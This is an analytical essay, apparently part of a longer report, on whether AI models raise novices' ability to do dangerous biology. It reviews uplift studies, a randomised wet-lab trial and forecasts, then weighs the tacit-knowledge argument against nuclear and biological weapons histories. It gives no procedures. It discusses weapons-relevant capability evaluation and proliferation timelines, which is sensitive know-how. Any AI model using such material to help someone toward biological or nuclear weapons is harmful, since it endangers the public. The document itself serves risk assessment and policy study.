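Newer tests use real laboratory records. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that a laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably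 could not. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so agents may have lost marks for choosing different but equally good experiments.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a similar test, with 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI tested its own models along with others. Like LabBench, the test covers what to conclude from an experiment, not how to carry one out.

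### What a novice can answer with a model

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy did the written tasks over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet, in alternation. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

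The share of right answers was about 5 per cent for novices without models and just over 17 per cent for novices with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline says novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the share of right answers. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models, while experts without models scored 22.2 per cent. The novices with models also outscored the experts on two of the three other sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

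However, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. Novices who deferred more to the models did better. Much of the uplift may therefore have come from copying answers, which works on a written test but not at the bench, where the novice has to carry out the procedure by hand.

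A long virology task was the only set on which models brought no gain. Participants with models scored 53.4 per cent, while those without scored 58.2 per cent. All of them received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that models would otherwise have helped people find it. If so, part of the uplift on the other sets came from finding explicit knowledge faster. But some models also refused to help with the task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

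AI developers have run similar tests before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also say that earlier uplift studies were shorter and had as few as eight to ten participants.

### What novices did at the bench

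*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted an ordinary three-day task, getting harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's model o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group and three in the o1 group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet-only group and four in the o1 group, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for two and three people, respectively.

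One participant therefore accounts for the final difference. Experts also helped people who were stuck, so the study does not show what either group could have done alone. Its observations are more useful than its scores. In an early version, volunteers could talk to a model connected to a camera, but they found it distracting and mostly went back to text. They also repeatedly got instructions from the model to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

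Much better evidence comes from a randomised controlled trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. From June to August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

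The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols or technical teaching. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own.

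The table shows the success rates published by Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

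The models did not detectably improve success at all three core tasks, which was the main measure, chosen in advance. Four of the 77 people with access to the models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without access.

The clearest sign that the models helped was in keeping cells alive. Novices with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It passed the threshold among people who attended nearly every session (80 per cent against 63 per cent), but this was one of several comparisons, any of which could look significant by chance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. The models therefore seem to have helped people get started and get further, but not finish.

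### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so two more successes among those with models would have put their group ahead, with 7.8 per cent. The raw ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

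The trial can rule out very large effects. Four of the 77 novices with models succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 1 to 13 per cent. Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction was 12 per cent success with the internet and 27 per cent with models. If the true rate with models were 27 per cent, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 novices would be about one in a million.

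Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that AI models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit is 85.5 per cent. For the core sequence, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. On these estimates, a modest benefit is more likely than none. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that success at one task carries information about the others.

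The internet-only group's results also show that personal contact was not strictly necessary for these tasks, at least for people with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practise. More than half of the group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or an AI model, although biologists had expected this to depend on skills learned from a mentor. Five members completed the whole sequence.

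The low completion rates suggest the opposite. The 17 virologists in the survey had made the least accurate predictions, with medians of 30 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They may have forgotten how much they know, like the Russian weapons scientist who at first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that making an anthrax weapon would be easy.

The trial also left out much of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than much real work. But they also could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue for a year. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate AI's real-world effect.

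### Better advice from newer models

Poor advice, as well as a lack of manual skill, held the novices back. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials for the assembly task. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reanalysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent errors. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and that models released in 2026 gave more accurate advice.

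The trial is therefore weaker evidence for a tacit knowledge barrier than it first appears. Choosing the wrong piece of DNA is a failure of explicit knowledge, which a better model could correct without teaching anyone hands-on skill. It is less clear how many more people would then finish. Active Site supplied the DNA for the virus task, but only 18 per cent of participants with models completed it, although the models may have given bad advice there too.

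Nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models. The newest models in the 2025 trial were GPT-5, which participants received on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they received on 18 August. METR says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies usually release a model within days or weeks of finishing it. METR recommends running a large trial about every six months to check predictions based on written tests.

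After learning the results, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. Their earlier predictions had been much too high, so they may have overcorrected, especially if novices failed the assembly task mainly because of errors that newer models no longer make.

People who already have some skill may gain more than novices, because they can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question. METR wants researchers to start designing hands-on trials with experts, which will be harder to run. Surveys and reports from working scientists suggest that AI has helped them less with laboratory work than with desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that reached this conclusion.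 In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, cited in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54 per cent said AI was delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1 per cent said it was doing so in the laboratory. Neither the report nor the survey compared similar people with and without a model.

### Can the missing know-how be put into words?

The trials bear on a dispute about how much tacit knowledge matters for biological weapons. In a June 2025 working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge. They list what they call elements of success, such as obtaining materials and carrying out technical steps, and argue that a language model can describe all of them in words. They also point to people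 who taught themselves difficult techniques, including the Norwegian attacker of 2011.

To test this, Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory and recovering a live virus is only an early stage in making a weapon. They also assessed the answers themselves, whereas a novice would have to decide what to ask and whether to believe the reply.

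In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts often define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that better tools can put into words. She says a novice cannot spot a critical error in a model's instructions. Even correct instructions are only explicit knowledge, so reading them does not give a novice laboratory skill, and someone must still adapt them to local conditions. Some personal skill is unconscious, so an expert cannot describe it and may not know that a colleague has picked it up. She also argues that assessments of AI neglect team knowledge and the later stages of the work.

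| Claim | What the trials show |
|---|---|
| Words can carry the necessary know-how | Partly supported. Some novices completed the core tasks without a teacher, but most did not |
| Models already supply that know-how | Doubtful for mid-2025 models, which often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA |
| Novices cannot judge or adapt instructions | Supported for assembling DNA, less so for keeping cells alive |
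| Team knowledge and later stages remain barriers | Not tested, because people worked alone on separate early tasks |

Brent and McKelvey's argument fits the results of the internet-only group better than those of the group with models. If patient people can learn demanding work from text and video, they do not need an expert present. But if the models of 2024 had been as useful to novices as Brent and McKelvey suggest, the stronger models of mid-2025 should have made a larger difference in the trial. They might still make a large difference for someone who is more determined than a paid volunteer or who uses the models better, but participants who used models more did no better at keeping cells alive.

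The written tests also support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about judgement. When Zhang and colleagues' participants said they were completely certain of an answer, those with models were right only about 45 per cent of the time, and those without about 35 per cent, so the models slightly improved participants' judgement of their own answers. But her argument weakens as models improve, since novices do not need to recognise errors that a model no longer makes. They would still need to practise and adapt.

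Her evidence on teams and later stages comes from history, mainly from the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk. No laboratory trial of individuals can confirm or refute that evidence. But the evidence matters less if causing harm does not require a complete weapon by her definition, which critics of her earlier work had already questioned.

A better trial would include two more groups, one with written instructions checked by experts and one with an experienced teacher. If people with checked instructions did nearly as well as people with a teacher, bad advice would have been the main problem. If they did much worse, they would be missing something that teachers pass on but documents do not. The 2025 trial had neither group, so it measures how much AI helps people who already have internet access, but not how large the tacit knowledge barrier is.

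### What text, images, video and robots could convey

No study has compared these methods directly, so the table is a judgement based on the trials and on Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge.

| Kind | Text | Images | Live video | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Most of it, if the advice is right | Details that words leave out | Gaps the novice did not know to ask about | Known tricks, which experts build into the system |
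| Somatic | A description of the skill | What a good result looks like | Correction during practice | Replaces the movement without teaching it |
| Collective | Records of a team's decisions | Little | Some advice, as from a distant colleague | Fewer people needed, but not none |

Text works best for relational knowledge. A model trained on many accounts of the same technique could have advised Collins's laser builders to keep the capacitor close to the electrode, if someone had written this down. It could not have alerted the Fogbank engineers to an impurity that nobody had noticed.

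In the 2025 trial, 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, and the people who uploaded more did no better at keeping cells alive, even though pictures should help with trained judgement, such as telling healthy cells from dying ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. This supports the idea that some skill cannot be conveyed in words, but it also shows that a recording can teach part of it without personal contact.

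An assistant watching live video could teach more than YouTube because it could point out the novice's mistakes. Olvera expects AI systems to be able to comment on laboratory movements as they happen. The camera system that reported a nonexistent red button at Los Alamos was an early version, and newer ones may be much better. Even a good one would miss some of what Olvera describes, such as the pressure of a thumb on a pipette or the faint smell of a contaminated culture. Novices would still have to practise, although quick correction could reduce the number of attempts they need.

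Automation, as in a cloud laboratory, means the customer doesn't need somatic skill. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which people chose the problem and the limits, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments, and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. Ginkgo's staff also improved the biological materials partway through, which accounted for some of the gain.

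## Whether the argument overstates the barrier

Critics of the barrier argument think it overstates the importance of missing skill. They blame many of the failures on other shortages and point to countries that taught themselves. They also say that the evidence is selective and that the argument is hard to disprove. The table compares the main cases. "Contact" means help from people who had already done similar work. The times are only roughly comparable because they have different starting points.

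| Case | Documents | Materials and equipment | Contact | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | A spy's description | Had to build the industry | None | Worked in 1949 | 4 years |
| British atomic bomb | A manual written from memory | Had to build the industry | About 20 Los Alamos veterans | Worked in 1952 | 5 years |
| Livermore | All of Los Alamos's files | American stock | Some | Failures, then success in 1955 | 2½ years |
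| Chinese atomic bomb | Some papers, no blueprints | Enrichment plant largely equipped by 1960 | Soviet advisers until 1960 | Worked in 1964 | About 9 years, the last 4 alone |
| Pakistani enrichment | Dutch centrifuge papers | Bought abroad | Khan's own experience | Enough uranium for a weapon | About 10 years |
| Libyan enrichment | Drawings | A few assembled machines, many parts | A foreign expert, then suppliers | No complete cascade | About 20 years, with breaks |
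| Tu-4 bomber | None, but three captured aircraft | Most of what it needed | None | Flew in 1947 | About 2 years |
| Stepnogorsk anthrax plant | Full protocols | Samples and a modern plant | The weapon's designers, after a failed start | Weapon by 1988 | About 5 years |
| Aum's biological effort | Published science | Money, but probably no dangerous microbe | None | No known casualties | 6 years |

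### Which cases isolate skill

The clearest evidence that a lack of skill caused a failure would be a group that failed despite having the documents and materials, then succeeded once experienced people arrived. Only Stepnogorsk comes close, but the specialists who arrived there also brought equipment. Livermore had all the documents and did not need to produce its own uranium or plutonium, but it chose unusual designs that might have failed no matter who built them.

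The Soviet and British timetables also don't show how much time was spent acquiring skill, because design work overlapped with the production of fissile material. Dennis concludes that in both countries tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew", but this doesn't establish how much the reinvention delayed them. Pakistan's timetable is similarly hard to interpret, because it was learning and buying at the same time. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Pakistan lacked both expertise and technology, and sent agents to its embassies to buy what it needed.

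Libya is awkward for the barrier argument for a different reason, because it failed despite years of contact with a foreign expert.

### Scarce material, weak will and bad management

One rival explanation is a shortage of fissile material, but for states this overlaps with a lack of skill. A government that cannot buy enriched uranium has to make it, and if its engineers cannot get centrifuges to run, the shortage is partly due to a lack of skill. Treating the two as separate causes would then understate the tacit knowledge barrier, though blaming skill would overstate it if an export ban stopped the centrifuges.

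Weak political will is easier to separate from skill, at least in principle. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries able to make nuclear weapons have stopped short and seem satisfied with having the option. The small number of nuclear states is therefore poor evidence that bombs are hard to build. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says that all but Iraq and Syria chose to stop or were persuaded to. Nobody can tell from a decision to stop whether the engineers would have succeeded.

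The most developed rival explanation is bad management. Hymans writes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 definitively failed, and that even the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. He blames rulers in developing countries for undermining the professionalism of their scientists and technicians. A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes two of his cases. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Tito ordered Yugoslavia's generals to do the same, but they did not succeed. In China, by contrast, Nie Rongzhen was free to make good use of his staff's nationalism and professionalism. The reviewer accepts that good management matters, but notes that Hymans has a far more ambitious aim, to establish a general theory of the efficiency of nuclear weapons projects.

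A lack of tacit knowledge alone cannot easily explain the slowdown. Civilian reactors, foreign training and published research were more widely available after 1970, so skill should have become less of an obstacle. Bad management is one other possible explanation, but there are more. Many of the countries with the strongest industries had already built a bomb or decided against it, so those that started later may have been weaker in several ways. They also had to work around a treaty and export controls that the first nuclear states never faced.

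A change of leadership could help to distinguish the effects of bad management from a lack of skill. If a ruler stops interfering and the same staff succeed within months, they probably had the skill all along. If they still need years of trials, they also lacked skill, though bad management may have kept them from acquiring it.

### Centrifuges built by small teams

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) is the most direct counterexample to the barrier argument. Kemp argues that nearly all states could now build a basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. His evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, formerly secret American and British government studies, and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. His claim resembles what the Nth Country Experiment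 suggested about designing a bomb on paper and what Brent and McKelvey argue about biology.

His chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) reports that, of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 started with small, simple machines, and 14 developed these to a level suitable for making weapons without foreign assistance. Summaries of his research differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says he examined 21 programmes, and Jenkins puts the number that needed no outside help at 13. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, plus or minus 11, to get a basic design ready for mass production. This does not include the time needed to build and run a plant with thousands of machines, or to make a bomb.

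The teams were often very small. The early American and British programmes started in 1960, never had more than 15 technical staff and used only basic metalworking equipment. Each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Britain then hired unskilled workers, whom the chapter calls "milkmen", to make parts for its first pilot plant on an assembly line.

The centrifuge spread at first through people, as the cyclotron had, but later programmes could rely on documents written by someone who had built the machine. The centrifuge design came from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists had helped to perfect it by 1953. When they went home in 1956, they carried its principles in their heads. West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch designers learned the basic ideas in a long discussion with a third at a conference. In 1958 the United States brought one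 of the scientists, Gernot Zippe, to America to reproduce the Soviet machine. The American government then released his reports to the public, and almost all the later programmes used them.

The American and British teams are weaker examples of learning from documents than their speed suggests, because Zippe had just rebuilt the machine in the United States and the American government transferred the technology to Britain in 1960. Australia's programme may be a better example. Its team of three to six people took almost six years, the longest of any independent programme on record. But the difference in total labour was much smaller. Fifteen people working for 15 months would amount to about 19 person-years, and three to six people working for six years to between 18 and 36. Most of Australia's delay could therefore be due to the size of its team.

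Engineers can also develop centrifuges by trial and error, because they can usually see that one has failed and build another. The centrifuge case is therefore a poor basis for judging work with living microbes.

Another weakness of the 25-month average is that all 20 countries succeeded. It leaves out anyone who tried and gave up, so it cannot show how likely a new programme is to succeed. Successful technical directors may also underrate the difficulty, as former weapons scientists did.

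*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on recent programmes, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that countries such as Pakistan and Iran could not make centrifuges on their own and turned to illicit and questionable foreign procurement. In his chapter for Sokolski, Kemp replies that both countries had programmes before foreign help arrived and would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Neither side can prove its case, because both countries got help. Buying parts does not prove that a country was unable to make them, since buying may have been quicker.

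Kemp does not think every state could succeed. He told MIT News that the hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and that their own institutions seem to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq. This is close to Hymans's view. Jenkins adds that, by Kemp's own account, technology controls still delay a state, because its engineers have to develop the machines themselves and solve the problems that arise. The weak version of the barrier argument predicts roughly this kind of delay.

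### Does outside help speed up a programme?

If a lack of tacit knowledge slows programmes down, help from experienced people should speed them up. The evidence on centrifuges is mixed. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski, Khan's drawings probably slowed Pakistan down, because they showed an advanced machine that was hard to make and lacked important manufacturing specifications that would have hinted at the difficulty. In Iraq and South Africa, highly experienced German engineers seem to have shortened the time each country would have needed to develop a useful centrifuge capability. Kemp concludes that hands-on guidance and well-annotated documents are especially valuable.

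Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examined the average effect of "sensitive" nuclear assistance across many countries. He defined this as help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Using data from the second half of the twentieth century, he found that states receiving such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The main weakness is that only nine states had built nuclear weapons by 2000, and China, Israel and Pakistan were the main ones to have received this kind of help, so reclassifying a single country could noticeably change the result. Suppliers may also have preferred to help states that already looked likely to succeed.

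Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire weapons, particularly if they faced security threats. The skills they gained may be part of the reason. Dennis thinks India and Israel applied knowledge from their civilian programmes to their weapons. The foreign training that Carrigan found in almost every successful programme could have had the same effect, but she also found it in Iraq, which never built a bomb.

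The main weakness of Fuhrmann's study is that an agreement is a poor measure of what a country received. One agreement might lead to a few visits and another to a complete reactor. A government that already wants a bomb also has a reason to seek civilian help, so the agreement may reflect that ambition more than cause it.

Alexander Montgomery, by contrast, argued in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that nuclear assistance can impede the programmes that receive it. This fits Kemp's account of Pakistan. Montgomery's claim is hard to test because there have been few weapons programmes, and those in the most trouble have the strongest reason to ask for help. Assistance could therefore seem to slow programmes that would have been slow anyway.

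None of these studies tests the barrier argument directly, because "assistance" can mean people, documents or equipment. The Soviet Union sent China all three. Suppose that an experienced engineer saves a programme two years, while a set of misleading drawings delays it by two. A study that recorded both as assistance, with equal numbers of each, would find no average effect even though both mattered. A better dataset would record who worked beside whom and for how long, separately from deliveries of documents and machines. It would also measure how long each programme took to reach a fixed technical milestone, rather than whether a country started one, because that decision is political.

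### Hidden successes and unknown failures

Outsiders find out about some programmes much more easily than others. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski, the Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but the United States did not learn of any such Soviet plants until about 34 years later, after the Soviet collapse. Iraq's centrifuge programme was discovered only after the 1991 war, and Libya's went unnoticed for about 16 years. Failed programmes may be better documented because some end in inspections or trials, which give researchers records and people to interview.

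A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let p be the true share of programmes that succeed, s the chance that outsiders hear about a success, and f the chance that they hear about a failure. The share of successes among the programmes they know about is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that half of all programmes succeed, and that outsiders learn of 30 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures. Only a quarter of the programmes they know about will then be successes, which makes the technology look much harder than it is. If they instead learned of 90 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures, three-quarters would be successes.

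The direction of the bias depends on the technology. A centrifuge plant or a store of biological weapons is easy to hide, so the known cases may make success look rarer than it is. A terrorist attack is hard to hide, but a group that tries to grow a microbe and gives up may never be noticed, so the known terrorist cases may make success look more common than it is. Better records of known attempts would not remove this bias, because it comes from the attempts nobody knows about.

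### Making the argument testable

Defenders of the barrier argument can explain any result after the fact. If a programme fails, they can say its staff lacked tacit knowledge, and if it succeeds without teachers, they can say the staff already had it. Either explanation may be correct. Tupolev's engineers, for example, already knew a lot about bombers. But if success is the only evidence of skill, the argument is circular and no case could count against it.

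In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Lynn Eden asks whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims about tacit knowledge will still hold for CRISPR, a new gene-editing method, and how anyone would know. She suggests finding out exactly when tacit knowledge matters, how often CRISPR makes errors and what determines the error rate.

Researchers could measure skill independently of a project's outcome by recording error rates before the project began. They could ask how many of the staff had done each task before and with what materials, then give everyone a standard exercise and count the failures. The exercise would have to differ from the project, or the researchers would be measuring the outcome again. To measure collective skill, they could compare an established team with equally experienced people who had never worked together.

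Historians could ask specialists who don't know how an old programme turned out to rate its staff's tacit knowledge from personnel records. If tacit knowledge matters, programmes with low ratings should have taken longer than highly rated ones with similar money, materials and management. If they did not, either the argument would be wrong for that technology or the effect would be too small to detect.

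Predictions are also valuable because they can turn out to be clearly wrong, as the forecasts for the 2025 trial with laboratory novices did.

### How the strong and weak versions compare

Rival causes weaken the strong version of the argument more than the weak one, because the strong version claims that missing skill stops programmes, and hardly any case shows a lack of skill doing this by itself. The weak version claims only that missing skill delays programmes, so other shortages can add to the delay, although in most cases nobody can say how much of it was due to skill.

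Kemp's evidence rules out the strong version for basic centrifuges, at least in countries with ordinary engineering industries. The weak version is consistent with the average development time of about two years. But that is short compared with the decade Pakistan needed to enrich enough uranium for a weapon, so tacit knowledge may give diplomats little extra time with this technology.

Selective evidence is also a bigger problem for the strong version, because a single secret success could refute it. Hidden cases make the weak version's estimates of the delay less reliable, but they do not show that there was no delay.

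Circularity is the only objection that is more serious for the weak version than for the strong one, because the weak version is compatible with almost any timetable. Its defenders have to predict how much longer a team without experienced help should take before they know the result.
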